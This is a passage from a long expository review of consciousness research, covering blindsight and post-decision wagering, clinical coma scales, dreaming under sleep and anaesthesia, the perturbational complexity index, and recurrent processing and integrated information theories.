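for each pound at stake. Someone who felt this way would bet low on every trial even if he knew his chances exactly. Nobody measured GY's own dislike of losses in this experiment, so the calculation shows only that his bets have a possible explanation other than lack of awareness.

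Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, sets out further objections, including one from Colin Clifford and colleagues, who reproduced GY's pattern with a signal detection model that used the same evidence for his judgements and his bets. Persaud answers that GY still used the evidence well for his judgements but not for his bets, which is hard to explain unless he was unaware. But an ordinary reluctance to risk the larger stake could also explain this.

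Zoltan Dienes and Anil Seth devised a version of wagering that avoids the problem of losses. People bet either on their own judgement about a letter string or on a random process. Their attitude to risk did not affect these choices, and their judgements were above chance even when they preferred to bet on the random process. This is better evidence that people can have knowledge they do not know they have, but it concerns a learned rule rather than whether anyone saw anything. Seth objects to wagering more generally in his reply, *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness*. A higher-order theorist could narrow the gap between the two by arguing that a suitable higher-order representation makes seeing conscious, but would then be relying on the theory to interpret the bets.

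It is also uncertain whether blindsight patients see nothing. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* cites studies in which blindsight seemed to disappear when patients could use a graded scale, as with the patient who had learned to separate clarity from confidence. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* describes eight patients with cerebral blindness, all of whom reported something in the blind field at least occasionally. Four did so on more than a tenth of trials, with remarks such as "I could sense there was movement". If GY had weak experiences of this kind, his bets would show only that he put little trust in them.

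### Absorption, and confidence without awareness

A pianist absorbed in a piece hears the music without thinking about her hearing. If no higher-order state accompanies her hearing, she is a counterexample to Rosenthal's first premise. He can reply that she has a higher-order state but would not expect to notice it, because it is unconscious. This reply is consistent, but it means that her sense of having been too absorbed to reflect is not evidence for or against his view.

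Higher-order theorists treat a similar case, absent-minded driving, differently. A driver arrives home with no memory of the road, though she steered and braked correctly throughout. *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* lists this, along with blindsight, as a classic example of unconscious perception in these theories. But she may have seen the road and forgotten it, just as people in the inattentional blindness experiment may have seen the gorilla and forgotten it.

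Asking a driver about her state during the drive would not help much, because the question could change that state. Researchers who used wagering to measure awareness found signs of this in a card game. People began choosing from the profitable decks at least 30 cards before they were willing to bet heavily on them. When the researchers questioned them about the game every tenth trial, this gap disappeared. According to Scientific American, examining what they knew made them more aware of it. A measure that requires people to assess themselves may therefore produce the awareness it is meant to detect.

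There is also some evidence of confidence without awareness. *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* cites a patient who had no visual experience in half of the visual field but bet as much on answers there as on answers in the intact half. These bets don't show that the patient's confidence tracked accuracy, however, because the patient may have bet as much on wrong answers as on right ones.

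In *Blind Insight*, Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014) report that some people performed a task at chance, yet their confidence still distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. An ideal self-rater could not do this, but it is possible if confidence draws on information that the answers do not use. Fleming and Lau describe a model in which one sample of evidence produces the answer and a second produces the rating. If people cannot use information to choose an answer, their accurate confidence is a doubtful sign that they are aware of that information.

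### Beings with simple minds

Critics often object that higher-order theories would, as *Towards a comparative science of emotion* puts it, implausibly deny phenomenal consciousness to many animals, perhaps all of them. Newborns raise the same difficulty. If conscious pain requires the thought "I am in pain", a being with no concept of pain or of itself cannot be in conscious pain.

Many higher-order theorists answer that the representation can be much simpler than that, and some say it resembles perception more than thought. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes the approach as requiring a system to monitor its own processes, but not to have sophisticated or human-like thought. Infants who ask for help when unsure, and monkeys that decline difficult trials, may meet such a requirement. Lau accepts part of the objection, saying that some animals may not be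 conscious, while a robot or computer program might be.

An easier requirement also makes more machines candidates for consciousness. In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to classify pictures, such as handwritten digits. Each network output a classification and an estimate of the probability that the classification was correct. In the undamaged networks used for comparison, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was close to the ideal value of 1. If monitoring one's own processing is enough for consciousness, these small networks are candidates.

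A higher-order theorist can say that the second output only predicts whether an answer is correct and does not represent the network as seeing a digit. But a newborn's sense of uncertainty might also be only such a prediction, so the theorist needs a condition that the newborn meets and the network fails. Recent work has begun to propose extra conditions. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) accepts the higher-order view that conscious access involves representing first-order content again in a separate place, but adds that the second representation must be in a discrete format made of categories that can combine. This proposal would still need an argument linking access to experience. It also may not distinguish newborns from the network, since nobody has shown that newborns' representations have this format.

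Webb and colleagues also simulated damage to the primary visual cortex by reducing activity in the network's first layer to a hundredth of its normal strength. The network still classified images well above chance, but its meta-d′ fell to about zero. The researchers compare this with blindsight, but note that some data put patients' meta-d′ above zero. Few people would credit the network with experience, so the same pattern in a patient is, on its own, poor evidence that she has lost any. The conclusion that she has lost experience depends on her saying that she sees nothing.

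### Monitoring and loops

The networks also show that a system can monitor itself without the causal loops that other theorists look for. In a trained network, activity runs from the image through successive layers to the two outputs, and none of it returns. Tononi and Koch would therefore deny that the network is conscious, however accurately it rated its own answers. In the ring of lights, activity returns to every light, but none of them represents what the ring is doing. A higher-order theorist has no reason to call the ring conscious, while someone who thought that any loop was sufficient would have to.

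Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, help locate this disagreement by sorting theories according to the level of description each takes to be critical for consciousness. They separate a system's computations from its intrinsic causal structure. A system's estimates of its own accuracy naturally belong to the first level, and the return of activity to the parts that produced it belongs to the second. Which level matters for consciousness could not be settled by better data on confidence.

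In human brains the two may still go together. Damage to particular brain regions can impair people's confidence judgements while sparing their decisions, and the networks did not reproduce this. Webb and colleagues suggest this may be partly because their model lacks features that seem important in those regions, including recurrence and feedback from higher areas to lower ones.

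## Arousal and wakefulness

A patient who arrives in hospital limp and silent after a car crash can't give a confidence rating, so doctors start with arousal. They judge it from whether her eyes open, whether her brainstem reflexes work and, over the following days, whether she passes between sleep and waking. They then give her a state label, such as awake, asleep, anaesthetised or comatose, which serves as a proxy for whether, or how far, she is conscious.

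### How clinicians assign state labels

In the first hours after an injury, doctors mostly use the Glasgow Coma Scale. The examiner gives 1 to 4 points for eye opening, 1 to 5 for speech and 1 to 6 for movement, so totals run from 3 to 15. A patient who opens her eyes only when the examiner pinches her (2), groans without forming words (2) and pulls her hand away from the pinch (4) scores 8. Doctors conventionally class a head injury with a total of 8 or less as severe, and often use the same threshold as a rough definition of coma.

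All three parts of the scale depend on muscles. In locked-in syndrome, usually the result of brainstem damage, a person is conscious but can move little except her eyes. She opens them without prompting (4) but cannot speak (1) or move her limbs (1), so her score is 6, lower than the groaning patient's.

For patients who remain unresponsive for weeks, clinicians often use the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. It has 23 items in six groups, covering hearing, vision, movement, the mouth and speech, communication, and arousal. The diagnosis depends on which behaviours appear, not on the total score. A patient in a coma doesn't open her eyes, even in response to pain, and has no cycle of sleep and waking. If her eyes begin to open but everything she does looks like a reflex, such as turning towards a loud noise, she has unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. One definite sign of behaviour beyond reflex,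 such as following a moving mirror with her eyes, puts her in the minimally conscious state. She is no longer in that state once she can communicate reliably or use everyday objects properly.

Misdiagnosis is common because one behaviour can change the diagnosis and patients do more at some hours than at others. Estimates of the rate reach about 40%. These estimates usually come from comparing ordinary bedside observation with more systematic testing, so even the "correct" diagnosis is a judgement about behaviour.

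Sleep researchers label sleep stages without relying on behaviour. They record EEG, eye movements and muscle tone, divide the night into 30-second blocks and assign each block a stage. Non-rapid eye movement (non-REM) sleep runs from N1, the drowsy transition, through N2 to N3, when large slow waves are prominent in the EEG. In REM sleep, the EEG looks more like that of waking, the eyes dart about and most muscles go slack.

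### One scale, two axes or more

The neurologist Steven Laureys popularised a diagram that plots these states on two axes, rather than on the single scale from coma to alert wakefulness that their labels suggest. The horizontal axis is arousal and the vertical axis is awareness, meaning the content of experience. Coma is at the bottom left and normal waking at the top right, with drowsiness and deep sleep on the diagonal between them. Unresponsive wakefulness falls well off the diagonal at the bottom right, with high arousal and little or no awareness, and so does dreaming in REM sleep, near the top left.

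Eye opening and sleep-wake cycles determine only a patient's position on the diagram's horizontal axis, wakefulness. Her position on the vertical axis, awareness, has to be inferred from other evidence, usually behaviour, so the diagram doesn't provide a new way of detecting awareness.

In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen reject the idea that consciousness varies along a single scale. They argue that being conscious does not come in degrees, because either there is something it is like to be a creature or there isn't. In their view, a person who experiences fewer things, or experiences them less clearly, is no less a subject of experience. They also argue that states such as dreaming, sedation and minimal consciousness differ in several respects, including what kinds of content can enter experience and how freely the person can use that content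 in thought and action.

A dreamer may experience a rich visual scene but fail to notice a voice in the room. A minimally conscious patient may follow a mirror with her eyes but be unable to sustain a train of thought. If one state counts as higher than another only when it is at least as high in every respect, neither of these states is higher than the other. To rank them on a single scale, we would have to decide how much weight to give a vivid scene relative to responsiveness to one's surroundings, and no fact about the brain obviously settles that.

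The case against ranking conscious states on a single scale holds even if experience comes in degrees. But nobody has clear guidelines for choosing the dimensions that would replace that scale, or how many to use. Describing how conscious states differ also doesn't settle whether a particular patient with unresponsive wakefulness has any experience.

### Awake, with doubtful experience

Patients with unresponsive wakefulness are the main reason not to equate arousal with consciousness. Their brainstems still maintain a cycle of open and closed eyes, often despite massive damage to the cortex or its connections. Some of these patients may nevertheless have experiences, since about a fifth of the patients in a coma or vegetative state in Bodien's sample responded to commands in a scanner, so open eyes are weak evidence for or against consciousness.

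Absence seizures separate arousal from responsiveness for a few seconds at a time. A child stops mid-sentence and stares, then carries on talking, often without knowing that anything happened. She may have had no experience during the seizure, or a reduced one that she didn't remember. Strong rhythmic waves occur across much of her cortex about three times a second during the seizure, so a great deal of brain activity can accompany an apparent loss of consciousness.

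### Experience without wakefulness

Dreams show that consciousness can occur without wakefulness. Researchers once linked dreams mainly to REM sleep, but *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* reviews experiments in which researchers wake people and question them, and reports that people describe experiences from every stage of sleep.

In *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm*, Francesca Siclari and colleagues (2013) measured how often people report experiences when woken from sleep. Seven people spent 44 nights in a laboratory, where a sound woke them every 15 to 30 minutes. They were questioned 778 times about the last thing they had been experiencing, if anything. They described an experience after 77% of awakenings from REM sleep and 34% of awakenings from non-REM sleep. The researchers counted separately the times when people felt they had been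 experiencing something but could not say what. The 34% would have been close to zero if non-REM sleep were a good stand-in for the absence of experience.

In *The neural correlates of dreaming* (2017), Siclari and colleagues compared dreaming with dreamless sleep within the same sleep stage. They found less slow EEG activity over the back of the cortex before awakenings that produced dream reports. By monitoring activity in this region during non-REM sleep, they predicted with about 87% accuracy whether a sleeper would report a dream.

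*The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, a commentary on the 2017 work, disputes this result. Some later experiments partly replicated the result, but Wong and colleagues, who used the same method of repeated awakenings and analysed the recordings blind, found no significant difference between awakenings with and without recall. This dispute affects the EEG marker but not the frequency of dream reports in non-REM sleep.

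Anaesthesia can also leave people unresponsive but dreaming. In *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015) gave each drug to a separate group of six healthy volunteers until they no longer responded to anything, then questioned them a few minutes after they recovered. None of the 12 given propofol or xenon described an experience, though one given xenon had an impression of having felt something just before waking. All six given ketamine described long, vivid dreams unrelated to the operating equipment around them, and confirmed their accounts an hour later.

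Ketamine can also cause hallucinations as it wears off, and four of the six had them. But these four distinguished a long phase unrelated to their surroundings from a later one in which the room looked distorted. That makes it less likely that they invented the dreams on waking, although their reports are the only evidence of when the dreams happened.

The drug a person is given, like their stage of sleep, does not reliably show whether they are having experiences. *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, a scoping review, found only seven studies that specifically examined the brain activity behind such dreams. In one of them, Casey and colleagues repeatedly woke people from sedation, who reported experiences cut off from their surroundings under propofol as well.

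### The perturbational complexity index

*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI), a measure for judging whether someone is conscious without asking the person to do anything. Casali and colleagues reasoned that experience is both unified and highly specific, so the brain areas that support it should influence one another widely while each still responds in its own way.

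1. **Magnetic pulse.** A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which induces a current in a patch of cortex beneath it. The researchers repeat the pulse, typically 150 to 200 times at intervals of about two seconds.
2. **Recorded response.** Sixty electrodes on the scalp pick up the EEG. The researchers average the recordings across pulses, so activity unrelated to the pulse tends to cancel out. They use roughly the first 300 milliseconds.
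3. **Binary pattern.** A computer model estimates the currents at many points in the cortex that would explain the scalp voltages. Each point gets a 1 at each moment when its current passes a statistical threshold and a 0 otherwise. This produces a grid with places as rows and moments as columns.
4. **Compression.** An algorithm called Lempel-Ziv reads the grid as a string of digits and counts how many new chunks it needs to build it. It can build 0101010101010101 from three chunks (0, 1, and a repetition of what came before), but needs six for the less regular 0001101001000101.
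5. **Normalisation.** The researchers adjust the count for how many 1s the grid contains, because a grid with very few 1s has less room for variety.

If the grid has L entries, the algorithm needs c chunks and a fraction p of the entries are 1s, then

PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H), where H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is the entropy of the grid, which measures how unpredictable a randomly chosen entry is. If the grid has a million entries and 10% are 1s, H is about 0.47. A random arrangement of those entries would need about 23,500 chunks and score about 1. A brain response that needed half as many chunks would score 0.5.

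PCI can be low either because activity stays local or because it spreads widely but is uniform. Casali and colleagues showed both in one volunteer. When she was awake, a pulse set off a changing series of responses across distant areas, and her PCI was 0.51. During non-REM sleep, the same pulse produced a brief local response and a PCI of 0.21. A much stronger pulse then made many areas respond together in the same steady way, and her PCI was still only 0.23.

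The full study covered 208 recordings from 52 people.

| State | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deep midazolam sedation | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
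| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

Among healthy people who were awake, the index did not differ between those with open and closed eyes. The vegetative patients were also awake, but their values fell within the range for sleep and anaesthesia. One sleeper scored 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream when the researchers woke her. The index thus seems to track something other than arousal, although the highest score among vegetative patients (0.31) was almost the same as the lowest among minimally conscious patients (0.32).

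Casali and colleagues call PCI an index of the level of consciousness, partly because lightly sedated volunteers scored between 0.34 and 0.42. Minimally conscious patients had similar scores. These results don't answer Bayne, Hohwy and Owen's objection that states of consciousness differ in more than one way, because any single number would rank the states even if they did.

Sarasso and colleagues found that average PCI fell from 0.50 to 0.24 with propofol and from 0.47 to 0.17 with xenon. With ketamine it fell only from 0.48 to 0.44, and no volunteer scored below 0.35. The response stayed local under propofol and spread across the cortex as a uniform wave under xenon. All three groups were equally unresponsive, so responsiveness cannot explain the difference in PCI. The P3b would have been a poor indicator of the ketamine dreams, since earlier work had found that ketamine suppresses it,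 as propofol does.

### The cutoff and the patients above it

To use the index on one patient, a doctor needs a cutoff. Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, set one using 150 people who could report, at the time or after waking, whether they had been conscious. Of these, 102 were healthy and 48 had brain injuries but could communicate. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions (wakefulness, dreaming and ketamine) from the unconscious ones (dreamless sleep and other anaesthetics) without error. But the researchers chose the cutoff to separate these same people as well as possible, so its performance on new patients is a better test.

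Among 38 minimally conscious patients, 36 (94.7%) scored above the cutoff. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* describes an independent sample in which 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above it. The researchers used each patient's highest value across the stimulated sites. This is sensible when a pulse may land on damaged tissue, but it gives every patient several chances to score above the cutoff.

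Resting EEG can be less reliable in minimally conscious patients. Among 40 such patients in rehabilitation hospitals, many had the slow resting rhythms that doctors more often see in unresponsive wakefulness, yet all 40 had PCI values above the cutoff.

Patients who show no sign of awareness but have high complexity values are harder to classify. Casarotto and colleagues found 9 among 43 vegetative patients, and the later sample had 4 among 11. These patients may be conscious but unable to show it, or an injured brain may sometimes produce a complex response without experience. Nobody knows how often the latter happens, because no group of awake, brain-injured patients is known to be unconscious.

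The figures put a rough lower limit on how strongly a high value supports consciousness. If all 43 vegetative patients were unconscious, the 9 who scored high (21%) would be false alarms, and a high value would multiply the odds of consciousness by about 0.947/0.21, or 4.5. If unconscious patients scored high less often than that, the evidence would be stronger.

A low value is potentially much more informative than failure on the tennis task. Suppose that conscious but unresponsive patients score low as rarely as minimally conscious patients do, in 2 cases out of 38, and that unconscious patients always score low. A doctor who began by thinking a patient 50% likely to be conscious should then drop to about 5% after a low value, compared with 38% after failure on the tennis task. The first assumption is the doubtful one, because conscious patients who can show no behaviour may have more badly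 damaged brains than the minimally conscious patients, who were included because they could show some.

*Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* suggests that brief silences in cortical neurons explain the low values. In vegetative patients with PCI between 0.13 and 0.30, the neurons responded to the pulse and then fell silent, much as they do in deep sleep. Complexity stopped building up after about 197 milliseconds, compared with 272 in healthy awake people, and it tended to stop earlier in patients whose neurons fell silent earlier. If the silence causes the low score, some of these patients may have connections that could work again. A low score would then describe their present state but not show whether they have the capacity for consciousness.

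Most PCI recordings come from patients weeks or months after their injury, but doctors and families often face decisions about life support within days. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* reports an attempt to use PCI this early, on a critically ill patient whose other assessments suggested a vegetative state. One case can show that such a recording is possible in intensive care, but not how often the result would be right. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, an updated review by an international group of experts, describes the main advantage of TMS–EEG as bypassing damaged senses and muscles to test communication within the brain directly.

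### What the index measures

PCI is a measure of consciousness based on causal organisation. It tests that organisation by intervening on the brain with a pulse, much as holding one light dark distinguished the ring from the clock-driven chain. Brain areas that merely follow a common outside rhythm add little to the score, because averaging largely removes activity that isn't timed to the pulse.

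Recording spontaneous activity may nevertheless be good enough in practice. Colombo, Napolitani and colleagues (2019), in *The spectral exponent of the resting EEG indexes the presence of consciousness*, measured how steeply the power of the resting EEG declines from slow to fast frequencies. This slope distinguished propofol and xenon from ketamine and correlated highly with PCI. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* also looks for the differences between these anaesthetics in spontaneous activity. If such measures keep working in patients, doctors could do without the pulse, but they would be relying on a correlate of causal organisation that might not track it in an unusual brain.

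PCI doesn't measure Φ, the quantity that integrated information theory identifies with consciousness. Finding Φ would require comparing a system's causal power over itself with that of its parts, while PCI is calculated from a coarse response to pulses at a few sites. The two can even rank systems in opposite orders. A large feedforward network with many branches and delays could produce a widespread, irregular response to a pulse and score high on PCI, although its Φ is zero. The ring of three lights would score low even though it is a loop, because it would repeat the same sequence, which compresses easily. In a human cortex, a complex response that lasts for hundreds of milliseconds probably does involve loops, but a high PCI alone doesn't establish that.

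*Assessing Consciousness through Neurofeedback and Neuromodulation* suggests that PCI may solve the problem of subjectivity in assessing consciousness. PCI does not require the patient being assessed to report anything. But Casarotto and colleagues set its cutoff by asking people what they had experienced, so mistakes in those answers would put the cutoff in the wrong place.

Classifications of people as unconscious are the least secure. Casali and colleagues counted volunteers under anaesthesia as unconscious when they stopped responding to mild prodding, which ketamine shows to be a poor test. They also counted non-REM sleep as unconscious, although Siclari's sleepers described experiences after a third of awakenings from it. The 2016 benchmark improved on this by using reports after waking, but a person who dreamed and forgot would give the same answer as one who had no dream. Sarasso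 and colleagues think it unlikely that all 12 of their propofol and xenon volunteers forgot, since they were healthy, had received only one drug and answered within minutes. A recording also takes more than five minutes, and a brief experience during that time might leave no memory and little trace in the averaged signal.

If some people with low values were conscious but forgot their experiences, the case for calling a low-scoring patient unconscious would be weaker. The case for calling a high-scoring patient conscious would be less affected, because the high values in the benchmark came from people who were awake or who woke and described a dream.

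## Recurrence and integrated information

PCI doesn't explain why the kind of causal organisation it detects should come with experience. Two theories offer explanations by treating causal topology as a criterion for consciousness. Recurrent processing theory is mainly about loops in the brain's sensory areas. Integrated information theory applies to any physical system and includes a measure of how conscious the system is.

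### Recurrent processing theory

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed recurrent processing theory from experiments on vision. When a picture appears, signals from the eyes reach the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the brain, then pass to areas whose neurons respond to more complex features, such as shapes and faces. In monkeys, this feedforward sweep reaches V1 in about 40 milliseconds and most other visual areas within about 100. Neurons can already distinguish some kinds of object at this stage, and the signals can begin to prepare a movement.

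Neurons in the higher areas also send signals back to the lower ones. Lamme and his colleagues studied the effects of these signals by showing monkeys a small square made of lines slanting one way, on a background of lines slanting the other way. Each neuron in V1 responds to only a tiny patch of the picture. If the lines in its patch were the same, its first burst of activity was the same whether the patch lay in the square or in the background. But after roughly 100 milliseconds, the neuron fired more strongly if its patch belonged to the square. The lines in the patch were the same in both cases, so other neurons must have supplied the information. Under anaesthesia, the first burst remained but the later difference disappeared.

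Masking seems to interrupt recurrent processing. When a mask quickly follows a brief image, people often fail to see the image. Lamme attributes this to feedback about the image reaching V1 when the neurons there are already responding to the mask. Recordings from monkeys are consistent with this: a mask left the first burst of activity but removed the later difference between responses to a square and to its background. However, a mask could also keep the image out of the global workspace, so a workspace theorist would also expect people to miss it.

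Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh tested the role of feedback by stimulating the brain with magnetic pulses. A pulse over V5, a visual area that responds to motion, makes people see a brief moving flash. When a second pulse followed over V1 a few tens of milliseconds later, people often saw a weaker flash or none. The first pulse had started the activity in V5, so the second probably disrupted signals returning from V5 to V1. This intervention is better evidence that feedback matters than a correlation would be, but it doesn't show that feedback loops are sufficient for experience. V1 may not have to be part of those loops, since later researchers produced flashes in patients with damage to V1 by stimulating the parietal cortex, further forward in the brain.

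All of these results depend on what people or monkeys report. Lamme nevertheless argues that neural facts should sometimes take precedence over reports. Reports don't settle whether people consciously see the gorilla they fail to notice, and Lamme would compare this case with two clearer ones.

| Case | Loops within visual areas | Loops extending to frontal areas | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked image | No | No | Not seen |
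| Visible but unattended image | Yes | No | Not seen |
| Attended image | Yes | Yes | Seen |

If we go by report, the unattended image belongs with the masked one, but Lamme groups it with the attended one. He thinks the change from one-way to recurrent processing is the fundamental one, because loops let neurons combine features into figures and help strengthen the connections between neurons. Extending the loops to frontal areas mainly makes the result available for control and report. Masked images can also activate some frontal areas, so activity there can't be enough for experience.

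The comparison is useful but doesn't prove Lamme's conclusion, because the masked and attended images differ both in whether they produce loops and in whether they become widely available. Either difference could be the one that matters for consciousness. A workspace theorist could also argue that a masked image activates frontal areas too briefly to enter the workspace. Lamme could follow Mckilliam's strategy and argue that loops are the common cause of report, behaviour and brain activity in ordinary cases, but he would need to show that loops explain experience itself. So far, they explain how the visual system separates a square from its background, which a system might do without experiencing either.

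Loops are also very common. The spinal cord contains them, as does the ring of three lights. A defender of recurrent processing theory must either restrict the theory to certain loops in certain brains or explain why some loops matter more than others. Integrated information theory gives a general explanation for this difference.

### From axioms to physical requirements

Lamme started from the visual system, whereas Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory, starts from experience and works out what a physical system would need to have it. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out the current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They begin with the fact that experience exists, which nobody can coherently doubt, since doubting is itself an experience. They then list five properties, or "axioms", that they believe every conceivable experience has, and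 match each with a physical requirement, or "postulate".

| Axiom | Example: waking up in a bedroom | Physical requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | The experience exists for the person having it | The system must have causes and effects within itself |
| Information | It is this experience and not another | Its present state must single out a particular past state and future state |
| Integration | The left and right sides of the room belong to one experience | Dividing the system must reduce its causal power over itself |
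| Exclusion | The experience includes the bed but not the wall behind her head | One definite set of parts must count, namely the most integrated |
| Composition | She distinguishes the bed from her body and sees her body on it | Subsets of the parts must have their own causes and effects, which overlap |

The list leaves out the sense of self, the flow of time and the feeling of being somewhere, because Albantakis and colleagues think that people can conceive of experiences without them and sometimes have such experiences in dreams or meditation. Some items on the list are less obvious than others. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) defend exclusion as a reasonable assumption but concede that introspection doesn't make it evident.

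The move from the first column to the third is more contentious. Albantakis and colleagues call it an inference to a good explanation, not a proof. Someone could agree that her experience is unified but deny that its physical basis must be unified in the same way. A single story, for example, can be written on separate sheets of paper.

### What the least damaging cut destroys

To assess integration, a theorist needs to know what the system would do next from each of its possible states. The system might never enter some of these states by itself, so the theorist assumes that its parts can be set to any state. The theorist then imagines cutting connections by replacing their signals with random noise, and works out how much less firmly the present state determines the next one.

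The following two-unit example illustrates the idea but is not the official calculation. Units A and B can each be on or off, and at every step each copies the other's previous state. If A is on and B is off, then A will certainly be off and B on at the next step. Now cut the connection from A to B, so that B receives the result of a coin toss instead. B has only a one-in-two chance of taking the right state, and the probability of the expected outcome falls from 1 to ½. The loss is

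log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit.

By symmetry, cutting the connection from B to A also loses 1 bit, so the least damaging one-way cut loses 1 bit.

If A instead keeps its own state and drives B, but B has no effect on A, cutting the path from A to B still loses 1 bit. There is no path from B to A, so a cut in that direction loses nothing and the minimum is 0. A longer feedforward chain also always has a one-way cut that removes no real connection, which is why the theory requires loops.

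The minimum matters because a system is a single whole only if every way of dividing it would lose some information. The cuts run in one direction because, according to the theory, a part that affects the others but is unaffected by them doesn't belong to the whole.

In the official calculation, Albantakis and colleagues also measure how firmly the present state points to a past one, and take the smaller of the two losses. They compare cuts by dividing each cut's loss by the largest loss it could cause, so that they don't favour cutting off a single unit merely because that severs few connections. If cuts tie, they choose the one with the larger total loss. For the mutually copying pair, cutting both directions loses 2 bits over two connections, which ties with losing 1 bit over one, so the official value would be 2.

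In version 4.0 of integrated information theory, φₛ is the loss under the least damaging cut, and it is used to identify which set of parts is conscious. Φ had roughly this meaning in earlier versions, and people often still describe it that way. Albantakis and colleagues describe a network of six units with a φₛ of 0.15, in which a set of four units has a φₛ of 0.27 on its own. By exclusion, only those four form a conscious system together, even though the other two interact with them.

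Φ now measures how much consciousness such a system has. To calculate it, a theorist finds every subset of units with a cause and an effect that no division of the subset can fully account for. Albantakis and colleagues call these "distinctions", and they call the overlaps among their causes and effects "relations". Φ is the sum of the integrated information of all the distinctions and relations. According to the theory, the structure that the distinctions and relations form determines what the experience is like.

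### Why loops are not enough

A system needs loops to have a positive φₛ, but a system with loops can still have little Φ. Albantakis and colleagues compared two networks of six units in the same state. In one, each unit mostly copied the unit before it, like a longer version of the ring of lights. In the other, units with different roles formed a lattice with many overlapping connections.

The ring's Φ was 7.65, compared with 11,452 for the lattice. The ring was well integrated, with a φₛ of 1.74, but only single units contributed distinctions. In the lattice, 27 of the 63 possible subsets contributed, and more than 1.5 million relations connected them. Adding more units to the ring would not increase its φₛ.

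A different network had three pairs of units, with strong connections within each pair and weak ones between pairs. Cutting the weak connections had little effect, so the network counted as three small systems instead of one large one.

Integrated information theorists think this resembles the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. The cerebellum has several times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, yet people with severe cerebellar damage can still describe rich experiences. Tononi and Koch explain this by how the cerebellum is organised. Its small sheet-like modules process inputs and produce outputs largely independently of one another, so it should divide into many systems with little Φ each. The cortex has specialised neurons that also interact widely, and the back of the cortex in particular resembles the lattice.

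The brain's long loops present a similar problem. Signals leave the cortex, pass through the basal ganglia and thalamus deep inside the brain, and return. These loops affect what people think and do but don't appear to contribute directly to experience. Albantakis and colleagues argue that a cut across such a loop would do much less damage than any cut across a large cortical lattice. Adding the loop to the lattice would therefore lower φₛ, so exclusion leaves the loop out.

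This is a better answer than stipulating that cortical loops matter, but the cerebellum gives it only limited support. Neurologists knew that people could be conscious despite cerebellar damage before anyone proposed the theory, and nobody has calculated φₛ for the cortex or the cerebellum. Workspace theorists can also explain the difference by saying that the cerebellum doesn't make information available across the brain.

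The theory also makes a more distinctive prediction, that disabling silent neurons in the conscious part of the cortex should change experience even if no neuron's activity changes. Silent neurons should contribute to experience as long as they are able to fire. In a network of five units, Albantakis and colleagues found a Φ of 22.26 when a particular unit was on. Switching it off reduced Φ somewhat, but the unit still contributed, because it could have been on and that would have made a difference. When they disabled the unit by fixing it in the off position, Φ fell to 3.35.

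### The same algorithm on different wiring

Two systems can carry out the same computation with different causal organisation. Albantakis and colleagues give the example of three tollbooth control circuits, each with three on-off units. All three open the gate after eight coins and go through a matching cycle of eight internal states.

In the first circuit, the units interact extensively and Φ is 21.01. The second has the same φₛ but fewer distinctions and relations, and its Φ is 3.64. In the third, the first unit affects the other two but they don't affect it, much as the last digit of a binary counter changes with every coin, regardless of the other digits. The least damaging cut therefore has no effect, so the circuit as a whole is not conscious. Someone who saw only the coins, the gate and the sequence of eight abstract states could not tell the circuits apart.

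In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019), Hanson and Walker construct pairs of systems that perform the same computation with the same number of states, one with feedback and one without. Φ therefore can't be measuring efficient use of memory in these pairs. They argue that such pairs are the best cases for asking whether feedback adds anything to experience, because its usual practical benefits, such as doing the same work with fewer parts, are absent.

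The distinction also applies to recurrent processing theory, which can be read in two ways. On an algorithmic reading, a system is conscious if its procedure repeatedly uses its earlier results in the right way. On a physical reading, the parts that produced those results must also receive signals back. An engineer could replace a network that loops ten times with ten copies in a row, each passing its result to the next. The final result would be the same, but no copy would receive signals back from the copies after it. A computer can also simulate a loop between two neurons without having two physical parts that correspond to the neurons and act on each other.

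Global workspace theory has the same ambiguity. It could require a procedure that makes one item of information available to memory, language and planning, or a physical hub that sends signals to separate physical parts. In Chandaria and colleagues' classification, the first requirement belongs at the computational level and the second at the level of intrinsic causal structure. Experiments on human vision can't easily separate the two readings, because a mask or a magnetic pulse disrupts both the procedure and the physical signals that carry it out. Integrated information theory allows only the physical reading, so its proponents can deny that a computer is conscious however closely its behaviour matches a person's.

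### Simple grids with very high Φ

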